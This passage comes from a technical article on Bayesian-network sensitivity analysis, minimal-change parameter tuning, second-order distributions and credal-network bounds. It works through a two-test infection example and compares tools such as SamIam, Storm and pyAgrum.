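| Blood test, whole table | 0.27 to 0.090 | 0.106 to 0.031 | 3.7 |

Changing the whole table disturbs the distribution less, but only slightly in this case. It allows a slightly higher miss rate in return for a much lower false-positive rate. A test with both improvements may well cost more, and the distance doesn't take price into account.

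Sometimes changing the whole table has a larger advantage over changing one entry. In the fire-alarm network, Chan and Darwiche lower the probability that somebody tampered with the alarm from 2.87 to 2.5 percent by changing the alarm's table. Changing one entry could change the odds of some other query by a factor of up to 2.7, compared with up to 1.6 for changing the whole table.

Changing several tables at once is harder, because the requirement then contains products of entries. Each additional table multiplies the computing time by the table's size. The benefit can be modest. In the cow example, the nearest solution that changes both miss rates is about p = 0.305 and q = 0.098, at a Euclidean distance of 0.181 from the original values, compared with 0.187 for changing q alone.

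### Searching in a growing box

SamIam can't change more than one table at a time, and neither of Chan and Darwiche's methods covers a parameter that recurs in several tables. The algorithm in Salmani and Katoen's shorter 2023 paper, on minimal-change tuning, allows both. It uses parameter lifting in four steps:

1. Draw a small box around the original parameter values.
2. Use lifting to divide the box into accepted, rejected and undecided parts, until it reaches the chosen coverage.
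3. If there is no accepted part, double the size of the box and repeat the second step.
4. Otherwise, find the point in each accepted part that is nearest to the original values, and return the nearest of these points.

The last step is easy because the accepted parts are boxes too. Each parameter keeps its original value if that value lies within the accepted box's range for it, and otherwise moves to the nearer end of the range.

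Each larger box contains the previous one, so the algorithm searches the previous box again. This repeats work, but a single check is often enough to reject a small box completely. With the default size for the first box, the algorithm covers the whole parameter space in at most six rounds.

In the two-test network with a shared detection rate s, the search would start at s = 0.8 and expand in both directions. It would reach the solutions at 0.9 and above long before the useless ones below 0.1. Because each part it accepts has some width, it would return a value slightly above 0.9.

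### Checking a printed answer

Salmani and Katoen illustrate the algorithm with a network for COVID-19. A patient takes an antigen test and a PCR test. The antigen test detects an infection with symptoms with probability p = 0.72, and the PCR test detects any infection with probability q = 0.95. The probability that a patient with two positive results is not infected is

361 / (34900pq + 8758q + 361)

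At the original values this is 0.0111, but it must be at most 0.009. The paper gives the nearest solution as p = 0.92075 and q = 0.97475, at a distance of 0.0409.

Substituting the new values gives 0.00898, so the requirement holds. (The paper prints 0.008798, apparently with two digits swapped.) The changes are 0.20075 and 0.02475, and their squares add up to 0.0409. The paper gives this sum as the Euclidean distance, but the distance is its square root, 0.202.

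A smaller distance is possible. If the PCR test were almost perfect, with q close to 1, a value of p near 0.888 would be enough. That point is 0.175 from the original values.

The algorithm can miss this point because it stops splitting once it has classified 99 percent of the box. A box that extends 0.177 from each original value contains solutions near p = 0.89 and q = 1, but they fill only about 0.04 percent of it, so the search can leave that corner undecided, find no accepted part, and double the box. The accepted parts printed in the paper do lie outside this box and inside the next larger one.

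This is a weakness in the guarantee as well as in the example. Under the paper's definition of the problem, the answer for these settings must lie within 0.014 of the nearest solution, but the printed answer is 0.041 away. Coverage limits the volume of the undecided parts, but when there are several parameters, a part with little volume can still be long. With eight parameters, a cube that fills 1 percent of a box's volume is 56 percent as wide as the box. So the answer meets the requirement, but the claim that it is nearly the closest needs a separate check, such as a local search starting from it.

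The choice of adjustable entries matters even more. With p and q at their original values, lowering the PCR test's false-positive rate by a fifth would satisfy the requirement. The algorithm couldn't find this change because that rate wasn't one of its parameters.

### How far the search scales

Salmani and Katoen tested the algorithm on standard networks and compared it with Bayes Server, a commercial program that tunes one parameter at a time. With a single parameter, their program, built on Storm, was faster on several networks, but Bayes Server was about ten times as fast on others because it uses the simple form of a one-entry sensitivity function. The two programs' answers mostly differed by no more than the undecided share, for instance by at most 0.0001 with a coverage of 99.99 percent. With one parameter, volume is the same as length, so coverage controls the error.

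With more parameters, the running time depends heavily on coverage. These results are for win95pts, a network for diagnosing printer faults, and alarm, the patient-monitoring network, with a time limit of 30 minutes.

| Network and requirement | Parameters | Coverage | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts, at least 0.25 | 4 | 80% | 0.448 | 5 seconds |
| win95pts, at least 0.25 | 4 | 90% | 0.424 | 31 seconds |
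| win95pts, at least 0.25 | 4 | 95% | 0.410 | 19 minutes |
| win95pts, at least 0.25 | 4 | 99% | – | timed out |
| alarm, at most 0.30 | 2 | 99% | 1.091 | 2 seconds |
| alarm, at most 0.30 | 2 | 99.99% | 1.090 | 5 minutes |
| alarm, at most 0.30 | 4 | 85% | 0.890 | 2 minutes |
| alarm, at most 0.30 | 4 | 90% | – | timed out |
| alarm, at most 0.30 | 8 | 20% | 0.563 | 9 minutes |

The paper doesn't say whether these distances are also missing a square root, but that wouldn't affect which of two solutions is closer. For win95pts, raising coverage from 80 to 95 percent shortened the distance by less than a tenth but took more than 200 times as long. For most purposes, a quick, low-coverage search followed by a local improvement would be a better use of time.

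Extra parameters can make a requirement easier to meet, though they also slow the search. On the win95pts network, no values of two parameters raised the probability to 0.25, but values of four parameters did. On the alarm network, a search over eight parameters with 20 percent coverage found a closer solution than a search over four with 85 percent coverage.

In practice, the program could handle at most eight parameters. With sixteen, it ran out of memory after covering only 10 percent of the parameter space. But impossible requirements can be quick to recognize. For one eight-parameter problem, lifting rejected the entire parameter space in under two seconds.

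Salmani and Katoen conclude that shared parameters make tuning slower at the same coverage. For example, in one pair of runs on win95pts with eight parameters and 80 percent coverage, sharing raised the time from 4.5 seconds to 181 seconds. But on alarm, a four-parameter problem with sharing reached 99 percent coverage in 2.7 seconds, while the version without sharing timed out at 90 percent. The effect seems to depend on which entries share a parameter.

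### Choosing a better test or fixing the answer

Chan and Darwiche describe how tuning can be used to design a system or debug a model. In design, the entries describe something people can choose. Suppose a building's fire alarm has gone off, and the probability of a fire is now 0.37. The owner wants to add a smoke detector so that the probability is at least 0.80 if the detector goes off too. The modeller adds a detector whose entries are all 0.5, so that it initially carries no information, and then tunes only those entries. False-positive and false-negative rates of 11 percent are enough, so the owner can look for a detector with those error rates.

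For the clinic, a second test with a detection rate of at least 0.8875 is a specification of the same kind, and so is a kit with a detection rate of 0.9. Changing the table entry doesn't improve the test, so the clinic still has to find one that meets the specification and confirm its detection rate in a trial.

Even in design, not every solution is sensible. Lowering s₁ to 0.45 also meets the clinic's requirement, but it means using a worse first test. This lowers the probability of infection by making a positive result less convincing, without making any patient healthier.

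In debugging, the entries describe something nobody can choose, so whoever changes one is claiming that the old value was wrong. Chan and Darwiche outline a common way to build medical networks. People without medical expertise first estimate the entries from statistics and textbooks. Medical experts then compare the network's diagnoses with their own. If the network makes one diagnosis twice as likely as another, and an expert thinks it should be at least four times as likely, the experts look for entries to change.

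Changing entries to match an expert's judgement can be reasonable. A doctor may have seen hundreds of patients with a certain combination of symptoms without ever estimating the probability in one row of a table, so the doctor's judgement about the diagnosis is evidence about the entries. But a single judgement isn't enough to identify which entry is wrong, and minimal-change tuning doesn't take into account how reliable each entry is. In the two-test network, it would change the probability of infection first, even if that were the only carefully measured number.

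Ranges based on data can rule out some candidates. The trials support detection rates from 0.7 to 0.9, so 0.8875 is a plausible value for s₂, but 0.45 is not plausible for s₁. If 7 of 8 infected patients tested positive, a test with a detection rate of 0.45 would have done at least that well only about 2 percent of the time. SamIam also lets users lock entries, which is useful for well-measured values and for zeros that represent impossible events.

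If the only reason to change an entry is that the expert wants a different answer, the network's agreement with the expert afterwards doesn't support either of them. Checking other queries can still reveal the problem. Three of the four one-entry solutions for the clinic also lower the probability of infection after two positive results from 0.877 to 0.80, which an experienced doctor might reject. The side effects can be much larger in the fire-alarm network, where lowering the probability of tampering from 2.87 to 1 percent by changing the alarm's table could change the odds of some other query by a factor of almost ten.

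A modeller should keep a list of queries with trusted answers, leave them out of the tuning, and run them again after every change. *BayesL* (2025) introduces a formal language that can express such checks. One of its sample queries sets a student's chance of a high grade in a difficult course to 0.9, then checks whether the probability of a strong recommendation letter, given a high grade, is at least 0.7. If the letter depends only on the grade, the result should be the same before and after the change.

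## Putting probabilities on the possible entries

An analyst who is willing to weight the values in a range can put a probability distribution on each unknown entry and then study the resulting distribution of the answer. A distribution on an entry is a second-order distribution, because it assigns probabilities to probabilities.

The usual choice is a Beta distribution for a yes-or-no row and its generalization, the Dirichlet distribution, for a longer row. Both are easy to update with counts. If all values of s are equally likely at first and 7 of 8 infected patients then test positive, s has a Beta distribution with mean (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8 and standard deviation 0.12. One positive among 18 uninfected patients gives f a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

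Most methods also assume that the rows are independent. *A Characterization of the Dirichlet Distribution with Application to Learning Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 2013) divides this assumption into global independence, between the tables of different variables, and local independence, between the rows of one table. The assumption is the probabilistic counterpart of separate specification, and two tests from the same kit violate it.

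### When mean entries are enough

If the two tests have separate rows, the probability that both are positive is 0.1s₁s₂ + 0.9f₁f₂. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so the average answer is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.073, whatever the shapes of the distributions. An analyst can likewise find the average answer to any query without evidence by filling the tables with mean entries and running an ordinary calculation, provided the rows are independent and no parameter is reused. Under those conditions, each product in the sum contains a parameter at most once.

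With a shared s, the formula contains s², and the mean of s² is the square of the mean plus the variance. If s and f are uniform on their ranges, the average rises from 0.073 to 0.0741. The error from using mean entries can be much larger for rare events. Suppose two pumps of the same make share a failure probability that is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019. The mean is 0.01, which gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail. The correct average is 0.000181. Deng (2018) describes this effect in risk analysis, where the sharing is called state-of-knowledge correlation.

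Evidence causes a different difficulty, because the average of the posterior probabilities can differ from the posterior computed with the average entry. Let f₁ be either 0.05 or 0.15, with equal probability, and keep the other entries at their midpoints. After one positive and one negative result, the probability of infection is 0.283 or 0.116 respectively, and the average of the two is 0.200. The network with the mean entry f₁ = 0.10 gives 0.165.

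Both numbers are correct. The patient's own results are evidence about the test, because they are more than twice as likely if f₁ is 0.15. Updating on them raises the probability of that value from 0.50 to 0.71, and the average with these new weights is exactly 0.165. Van Allen, Greiner and Hooper state in *Bayesian Error-Bars for Belief Net Inference* (2013, first presented in 2001) that mean entries always give the mean answer. *Improved Mean and Variance Approximations for Belief Net Responses via Network Doubling* (Hooper, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2012) adds the missing condition that, with evidence, mean entries give the evidence-weighted average. This average is the one to use for this patient's diagnosis, and it is 0.163 if s and f are shared and uniform.

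### How far the answer spreads

The average leaves out how uncertain the answer is. With shared parameters, the log-odds of infection after one positive and one negative result are

ln(1/9) + ln(s(1 − s)) − ln(f(1 − f))

At the midpoints, the slope of this expression is −3.75 in s and −8.89 in f. A first-order approximation treats both slopes as constant, so that each parameter contributes its slope squared times its variance. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, which gives

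- from s: 3.75² × 0.2²/12 = 0.047, or 42 percent of the total
- from f: 8.89² × 0.1²/12 = 0.066, or 58 percent

The standard deviation of the log-odds is therefore about 0.34. If we treat the log-odds as normally distributed, a rough 95 percent range for the probability of infection is 0.09 to 0.28. Numerical integration over the rectangle of s and f values gives nearly the same range, 0.09 to 0.29. The exact bounds for the shared parameters were 0.073 and 0.329.

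Van Allen and colleagues apply the same idea, known as the delta method, directly to the answer to a query in any network with Dirichlet rows. They prove that the answer's distribution approaches a normal distribution as the amount of data grows, and that computing its approximate variance takes about as long as computing the answer. The resulting error bars can also help check the graph. If an expert is sure that a probability is 0.5 and the network gives 0.30 ± 0.04 with 99.9 percent probability, the arrows may be wrong. A result of 0.30 ± 0.25 would give no reason to suspect them, because that range includes 0.5.

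Hooper and colleagues avoid the straight-line approximation by doubling the network. For any fixed entries, the square of the answer is the probability that two patients with the same test results are both infected. An ordinary calculation on two copies of the network that share the same unknown entries therefore gives the average square, which is used to compute the variance. Doubling was more accurate than the delta method on small networks, but it scales badly. A hundred queries on the 37-variable alarm network took 282 seconds with doubling and 11 with the delta method.

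### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the answer among the uncertain entries. Each entry has two:

variance component = Var(mean answer for each value of the entry) / Var(answer)

total index = mean of Var(answer as only this entry varies) / Var(answer)

To compute an entry's variance component, we average the result over all the other entries and measure how much it still varies with this one. The component is the share of the result's variance that we would expect to remove by learning the entry's exact value. The total index also includes the entry's interactions with other entries, so it is never smaller than the variance component.

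An entry's variance component and total index can differ completely. Let x and y be the unknown probabilities of heads for two coins, each uniform from 0 to 1. The probability that the coins match is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Averaging over either unknown gives 1/2 for every value of the other, so both variance components are 0. But once one is known, the other usually matters, and both total indices are 1. One-way analysis starting at x = y = 0.5 finds a slope of zero for both entries, so an analyst relying on it would dismiss them.

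In the two-test network, the log-odds are a function of s plus a function of f, so s and f do not interact on that scale, and both indices are about 0.42 for s and 0.58 for f. The slopes alone would exaggerate the importance of f because they don't reflect that the range for s is twice as wide. If s and f had equal variances, f would account for 85 percent of the variance in the log-odds.

### Uncertain entries as extra variables

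Estimating these indices by random sampling can take millions of runs. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli compute them with a single larger network in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*. For each uncertain entry, they give the affected table an extra parent whose value is the value of that entry. The other entries in the row follow by proportional co-variation. *Computation of Variances in Causal Networks* (2013) had already used such parents to represent uncertain probabilities.

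The new tables can be too large to store in full. If a table has 18 uncertain entries and each can take ten values, the table becomes 10¹⁸ times as large. The method therefore stores it only as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays whose product gives any entry when needed.

This works because each uncertain entry affects only one row. The enlarged table is the original table plus one correction for each uncertain entry, and each correction has a very simple form. The size of the links between the arrays is at most the number of uncertain entries plus the square root of the original table's size, so it doesn't grow exponentially.

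The last step uses an algorithm from *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021), which used it for a different purpose, to find which observations would influence an answer most. The algorithm joins two copies of the network to obtain the variances, much as Hooper and colleagues do, and then eliminates variables as in an ordinary query.

The method allows only one uncertain entry per row, because each row must sum to one and two uncertain entries would therefore be dependent. The paper also assumes that all uncertain entries are independent, and it studies only queries without evidence. The method would need an extension to handle the two-test query with shared parameters.

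### What the experiments found

The main test used a network of 15 variables learned from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the COVID-19 pandemic. The query was the probability that a respondent expects serious economic consequences for their country. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli made 55 entries uncertain, each with a Beta distribution centered on its original value and a variance of 0.02. One table had 18 uncertain entries, yet the whole compressed network needed only 12,783 numbers.

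The Sobol indices often didn't match the one-way slopes. The entry with the second-steepest slope, 0.168, had indices of only about 0.0001. In a query about getting news mainly from the radio, the entry for respondents aged 18 to 30 had a slope of 0.161 but indices below 0.0015. For the economic query, the rank correlation between slopes and variance components was only 0.507.

That correlation is hard to explain. When there is no evidence and the entries are independent and occur once each, averaging over the other entries gives the same result as fixing them at their means. An entry's variance component is then its slope squared times its variance, divided by the variance of the answer. If every entry has the same variance, ranking the entries by variance component must give exactly the same order as ranking them by slope.

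Some of the entries probably had a variance other than 0.02. An entry with mean p can't have a variance above p(1 − p), which rules out 0.02 for means below about 0.02 or above about 0.98. The paper also gives two different slopes for the most important entry, 0.207 in the text and 0.0013 in the table of results. These rankings are therefore weak evidence against one-way analysis.

The interactions are a better argument for the method. One entry, whose total index was almost 14 times its variance component, applies only to respondents who don't know whether the pandemic will hurt them financially. The entry matters only if that group is large, and the group's size is also uncertain. A one-way analysis can't detect this interaction because it keeps the group's size fixed.

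Mean computing times ranged from 0.35 to 13.4 seconds across eight networks with up to 76 uncertain entries on average. Interactions accounted for at most about 15% of the variance for any one entry.

### Are the extreme corners too improbable to matter?

Bayesians object that lower and upper probabilities depend on combinations of entries that almost never occur. If the four entries of the two-test network are independent and uniform, the chance that all four lie in the worst tenth of their ranges is 1 in 10,000. The gap between the bounds and the likely values grows with the number of entries. Suppose a patient takes twenty tests, and each adds an error of up to 0.5 in either direction to the log-odds. The bounds allow a total error of 10 in either direction. If the errors are independent and uniform, they mostly cancel, and the total has a 95 percent chance of being within about 2.5 of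 zero.

Defenders of credal sets answer that the cancellation comes from assuming independence. If all twenty tests come from one kit and share the same error, the total stays within 9.5 with 95 percent probability, a range almost as wide as the bounds. Experts' errors may be shared too, if one doctor exaggerates every link between a disease and its symptoms. Henrion and colleagues drew each error independently in their noise experiments, so the results don't settle this. The researchers suggested studying systematic biases next.

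The best Bayesian reply is to put the shared error into the model, for example by representing a common bias as a variable with arrows to every table it affects. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, argues that ordinary networks already represent confidence in this way. In his example, a coin from a dishonest gambler is fair with probability 0.8 and has a 0.6 or 0.4 chance of heads with probability 0.1 each. The probability of heads is 0.5, as for an ordinary coin, but we are less sure of it because learning how the gambler made the coin could change it. For a single bet, this two-level model is equivalent to using a probability of 0.5. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) likewise finds no conceptual advantage in separating the two levels instead of using one joint distribution.

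This reply works if the modeller knows which biases to include and how large they might be. Often nobody does, and then the distribution over entries is as unsupported as an exact entry would have been. In the two-test network, the choice of distribution greatly affects the result. The uniform distributions gave a 95 percent range of 0.09 to 0.28. The Beta distributions from the trial counts have the same means but give roughly 0.03 to 0.55, again treating the log-odds as normal. That range is wider than even the bounds for separate rows, because the Beta distributions allow values of s and f outside the stated ranges. The bounds may therefore be too narrow as well, since they are only as reliable as the ranges used to compute them.

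The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also raises the objection that people who act on the average of a second-order distribution are back to using a single probability. If an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Averaging over the possible proportions can't justify both choices, because no single probability of blue makes both maximize expected winnings. A set of probabilities can justify them. Bayesians can reply that such bettors may suspect the urn is rigged, which a precise model can represent. Lassiter's *Representing credal imprecision* (2019) discusses the case for replacing sets with hierarchical Bayesian models, in which distributions have uncertain parameters of their own.

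Bayesians can also ask why the range for s should end at exactly 0.7. If a single number is too precise, so are two exact endpoints, and giving each endpoint its own range only repeats the problem. The encyclopedia gives the practical answer that a model should be only as complex as its purpose requires. For example, a model used to predict tides has to include the moon, even though a model of a cannonball's path can ignore it.

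An analyst can also use a set of second-order distributions. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) develops this idea in general, with credal sets over credal sets. The imprecise Dirichlet model is an example, but its usual output is a range for each entry, which keeps only the means of its Dirichlet distributions. An analyst who kept the full distributions could report a 95 percent range for each one and see how much that range depends on the prior.

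## How the answers compare on one network

The calculations so far give six answers for the probability of infection in the two-test network after one positive and one negative result. The answers differ because each is based on a different assumption about how the table entries can vary.

| Calculation | What can vary | Probability of infection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation | nothing | 0.165 |
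| One-way analysis, widest result | one entry at a time | 0.090 to 0.283 |
| Rough 95 percent range | shared s and f, independent and uniform | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| Shared parameters | s and f, the same for both tests | 0.073 to 0.329 |
| Separate intervals | all four entries, each on its own | 0.052 to 0.414 |
| Numerator and denominator bounded independently | all four entries, with different values in the numerator and the denominator | 0.045 to 0.597 |

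One-way analysis assumes that three of the four entries are exactly right. Its lowest and highest values come from different entries, s₂ and f₁, so no single entry produces the whole range. With shared parameters, both rates can be wrong at once, and an error in either affects both tests.

Using separate intervals drops the assumption that the two tests are alike and widens the range by 41 percent. The last range is wider still, but the extra width does not come from uncertainty about the tests. No permitted network gives an answer of 0.597.

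The 95 percent range is narrower than the range for shared parameters because it gives little weight to the corners of the rectangle. Its close match with the one-way range is a coincidence.

### Which ranges contain which

If all the calculations use the same intervals and the starting values lie inside them, the ranges from one-way analysis and from shared parameters always lie within the range from separate rows, which in turn lies within the range from independent bounding. The first two ranges lie within the third because every network allowed in one-way analysis or with shared parameters is also allowed with separate rows.

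The one-way range also lies within the shared range here, but it doesn't always, because changing one entry makes the two tests' detection rates unequal. For example, suppose an infected patient's tests disagree and the query is whether the first test was the positive one. If both tests have the same detection rate, the probability is exactly 0.5, whatever that rate is. Changing s₁ or s₂ alone can move it anywhere from 0.31 to 0.69, and changing both separately can move it from 0.21 to 0.79.

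An analyst whose software handles only separate rows can still get a safe answer for a shared kit, because the separate range is an outer range for the shared problem. The one-way range is only an inner range for the separate problem, so the analyst can't use it to show that an answer stays below a limit.

The 95 percent range has no fixed place in this order. If the distribution covers only the permitted rectangle, its exact 95 percent range must lie within the shared range, but an approximate one can extend outside it. The normal approximation used for the table would give a 99.9 percent range of 0.061 to 0.374, which passes the shared bounds at both ends. The Beta distributions from the trial counts gave a range wider than even the separate range.

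### Translating one problem into another

A modeller can turn a parametric network into a credal one by giving each row its own copy of every parameter it contains, with the same range. This can widen the range of the answer but never narrow it. In the two-test network, it widens from 0.073–0.329 to 0.052–0.414.

The opposite translation loses nothing. For a yes-or-no variable, each interval simply becomes a parameter of its own. For a longer row with corners A, B and C, the modeller can write

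row = aA + (1 − a)bB + (1 − a)(1 − b)C

where a and b each range from 0 to 1. The three weights always add up to one, and every permitted row corresponds to some choice of a and b. Any separately specified credal network whose rows have finitely many corners is therefore also a parametric network.

Translating the network into a Markov chain and then using parameter lifting can lose more than the sharing, because lifting also separates repeated uses of a single row. Suppose the query is whether both tests give the same result for an infected patient. The chain has to keep the first result while it draws the second, so it uses the row for s₂ in two states, one after a positive first test and one after a negative. Lifting can then choose s₂ = 0.9 in one state and 0.7 in the other:

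| Method | Probability that the tests agree |
|---|---|
| Credal network with separate rows | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Lifting on the chain, one box | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| Lifting after halving the range of s₂ | 0.55 to 0.83 |

The range from a single box would be right for a network with an extra arrow from the first test to the second.

Tuning is also related to credal inference, as Kwisthout and van der Gaag point out. Some choice of permitted entries brings a probability up to a threshold q exactly when the upper probability is at least q. In the two-test network, permitted entries can bring the probability of infection up to 0.40 if the rows are separate, but not if they share s and f.

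A credal algorithm looks for the most extreme value, while tuning usually looks for the smallest sufficient change. The lower probability of 0.052 is below the clinic's limit of 0.10, so the limit is achievable, but this value comes from a network in which all four entries have changed. Raising s₂ to 0.8875 would be enough to meet the limit.

Kwisthout and van der Gaag also define a version with two sets of evidence, in which one choice of entries must make two answers differ by at least a given amount. The separate ranges of the two answers aren't enough to decide this. With shared parameters, the probability of infection is between 0.708 and 0.973 after two positive results, and between 0.073 and 0.329 after one positive and one negative. Subtracting these bounds suggests a difference between 0.38 and 0.90, but when both answers use the same entries, the difference is only between 0.55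 and 0.82. The largest difference occurs at f ≈ 0.07, inside the range for f, so checking only the corners would miss it.

### What the programs accept and guarantee

In 2021 Salmani and Katoen compared SamIam and Bayes Server with their own prototype, which combines Storm with Prophesy, a tool for finding parameter values in Markov chains. They left out software for credal networks. The table adds pyAgrum, a free Python library for Bayesian networks and related models. It has two methods for credal networks. The rows for SamIam and Bayes Server describe the programs as they were in 2021.

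| Program | Uncertain entries it accepts | What it returns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamIam | one parameter, or several in one table with each in its own row | changes that meet a requirement | smallest change within one table |
| Bayes Server | one or two for sensitivity functions, one for tuning | sensitivity functions and changes | exact for those entries |
| Storm with Prophesy | any number, in any tables, shared or not | formulas, single solutions, maps of a parameter box | exact formulas; lifting proves which boxes meet a requirement |
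| pyAgrum, sampling | separate rows | a range for each variable | inner range |
| pyAgrum, loopy propagation | separate rows, yes-or-no variables only | a range for each variable | exact on polytrees, none on graphs with loops |

SamIam or Bayes Server could find the detection rate of 0.8875 for the clinic's requirement. Unlike them, Storm can represent a detection rate that two tables share, so it is the one to use for the range from 0.073 to 0.329. The two-test network is a polytree of yes-or-no variables, so pyAgrum's loopy propagation should give a range from 0.052 to 0.414.

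pyAgrum's *Credal Network*, the reference page for this part of the library, lists several ways to enter the ranges. The user can supply one network of lower probabilities and another of upper ones, set intervals row by row, or supply counts and let the imprecise Dirichlet model produce the ranges. A function checks whether the network is separately specified. There is one form of sharing, for networks that repeat the same table at every time step: an option called repetitive independence makes all the steps use the same entries.

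Variables with more than two values are a problem for loopy propagation. The library can convert them into yes-or-no variables, but this keeps only the lowest and highest probability of each new variable. This enlarges the credal sets, and the reference page warns of "huge imprecision" and recommends sampling instead.

Storm works on Markov chains, so using it requires translating the network first. The 2021 prototype did this automatically and used Prophesy to search for single solutions. Storm's documentation now describes two search methods within Storm. The one based on lifting can guarantee a result within a chosen distance of the best possible value. The other, gradient descent, doesn't let the user restrict the search to a region, so it could return a detection rate outside the range from 0.7 to 0.9. Storm also typically assumes that no parameter value removes a transition from the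 chain. A range for s that includes 1 would break this assumption, because the transition for a missed infection has probability 0 when s is 1.

Recent versions of Storm have moved closer to credal networks by accepting ranges directly. According to the Storm (2026) announcements, version 1.12.0 added verification of Markov chains with intervals as transition probabilities. In version 1.13.0, the Python interface gained exact intervals and conditional model checking, which computes the probability of one event given another, as needed for a query with evidence. The latest release is version 1.14.0, from August 2026. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk et al., 2026) presents interval models as one of the program's newer uses. Like lifting, an interval chain can't require a rate to be the same for two tests.

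The current version of pyAgrum is 3.4.0. The main changes in version 3.0.0 were to causal models, learning a network's graph from data, and file formats. SamIam's source code is public and mostly in Java, so a user could extend it.

### Choosing a method

The order of work matters because a cheap range is often enough. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Give every uncertain entry a range, and use the same parameter wherever entries have a common cause. If a particular threshold matters, write it down before computing anything.
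2. Remove the tables that can't affect the query, then vary each remaining entry alone over its full range. This shows where better data would help most. Don't treat an entry as exact merely because it has little effect alone.
3. Compute an outer range with a fast method, such as a relaxed circuit or lifting on a single box. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, stop.
4. If it doesn't, and the rows are separate, use 2U for polytrees of yes-or-no variables, credal variable elimination for small networks whose rows have few corners, and multilinear programming for rows given as constraints.
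5. If parameters recur, split the box and lift again. With only a few parameters, computing the formula and giving it to an exact solver may be faster.
6. If the exact methods run out of time or memory, report an inner and an outer range together.

Suppose somebody wants to know whether the probability of infection in the two-test network could exceed 0.5. Independent bounding gives an upper limit of 0.597, which doesn't rule it out. Separate intervals give an upper limit of 0.414, which rules it out without modeling the shared kit. With a threshold of 0.35, separate intervals aren't enough, but shared parameters are. With a threshold of 0.30, even the exact range for shared parameters includes values on both sides, so the answer depends on the true values of s and f, and a better algorithm can't help.

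Tuning belongs in this procedure only if someone can change the entries or has evidence that they are wrong. A distribution over the entries is a useful addition if there is a good reason for its shape, and it is best reported alongside the bounds.

### Checking the result

The easiest check is to put the reported entries back into the network and run an ordinary calculation. For the upper probability of 0.414, this confirms that the value is attainable, but not that it is the maximum. The entries can also reveal a modelling mistake. Here they include s₁ = 0.9 and s₂ = 0.7, which should be equal if both tests come from one kit.

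Storm's documentation has an example that is small enough to check in full. A protocol sends a file in two pieces over two unreliable channels, with up to five attempts per piece. If the channels' reliabilities are k and l, the formula that Storm computes for the probability of failure simplifies to

1 − (1 − (1 − kl)⁵)²

Both reliabilities can range from 0.1 to 0.9. With an absolute tolerance of 0.0001, Storm finds a minimum failure probability of 0.000573, with both reliabilities at about 0.897. Substituting those reliabilities into the formula gives the same value. The true minimum is 0.000495, which occurs when both reliabilities are 0.9. Storm's result is within the tolerance but 16 percent too high, so a small absolute tolerance may still be too loose for rare events.

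In another run, Storm looks for the reliabilities that keep the failure probability at or below 0.99. It accepts 95.3 percent of the box, rejects none of it, and leaves 4.7 percent undecided. Although Storm rejects nothing, the formula shows that about 0.7 percent of the box violates the requirement, all of it in the undecided part. For example, the failure probability is 0.998 when both reliabilities are 0.1.

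When no formula is available, an inner and an outer range together limit the error. For the shared kit, checking the corners of the rectangle gives an attainable value of 0.329, and lifting on four boxes gives an upper bound of 0.372. The true upper probability lies between these values, whether the maximum is at a corner or inside the rectangle.

Agreement between two approximate methods is weaker evidence. pyAgrum's tutorial runs sampling and loopy propagation on the same network and gets nearly the same results when no variables are observed, but different results when some are. A sampled answer outside the range from loopy propagation shows that the range is too narrow. The range may still be wrong if every sampled answer falls inside it, because sampling can miss the extreme networks.

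Enumerating a small part of the network can test the software. In the tutorial's six-variable example, both methods give a range of 0.364 to 0.693 for one value of a variable F. Without evidence, F depends only on its own table and those of two other variables, which together have five uncertain rows with two corners each. Checking all 32 combinations gives the same range, so both methods are exact here. However, none of these three variables has more than two values, so the agreement doesn't test the conversion to yes-or-no variables that the reference page warns about. The range for C, another variable in the example, would be a better test because C has a three-valued parent, and it requires only 18,432 combinations. Since the two methods differ when there is evidence, the test should include some.

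The ranges that go into a calculation need checking as well. pyAgrum's *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian networks using credal networks* adds noise to every entry of a network and computes the resulting ranges. At the smallest noise setting, 10⁻¹⁰, most rows barely change, but one entry ranges from 0.009 to 0.609. This is probably because the example supplies the network's own probabilities where the function expects counts, so the function treats a rare value as if it had almost no data behind it. Printing the converted tables before running any query catches this kind of error.

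## Deciding when a probability is only known to a range

A clinic that knows only a range for the probability of infection must still decide whether to treat the patient. Suppose treating an uninfected patient has a loss of 3, leaving an infected patient untreated has a loss of 7, and the right choice has a loss of 0. If p is the probability of infection, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) with treatment and 7p without it. These are equal at p = 0.30, so treatment minimizes expected loss when p is at least 0.30.

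Varying one entry at a time can make a decision look safe even though permitted combinations of entries reverse it. In the two-test network, the midpoint entries give a probability of 0.165 after one positive and one negative result, so the clinic shouldn't treat. No single entry can raise the probability above 0.283. If both tests share their rates, changing s alone gives at most 0.206 and changing f alone at most 0.272. But s = 0.7 and f = 0.05 together give 0.329, and the probability can reach 0.414 if the rows vary separately.

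### Four decision criteria

With a single distribution, the clinic would simply choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several ways to extend this rule to a set of distributions. Stated for costs, four of them are:

- interval dominance: reject an option if its lowest expected cost is above another option's highest expected cost
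- maximality: reject an option if some other option has a lower expected cost under every distribution in the set
- E-admissibility: keep an option only if it has the lowest expected cost under at least one distribution
- maximin: choose the option whose highest expected cost is smallest (the name comes from maximizing the minimum expected gain)

For the clinic, they give these results:

| Criterion | One-way, f₁ only (0.116 to 0.283) | Shared parameters (0.073 to 0.329) | Separate rows (0.052 to 0.414) |
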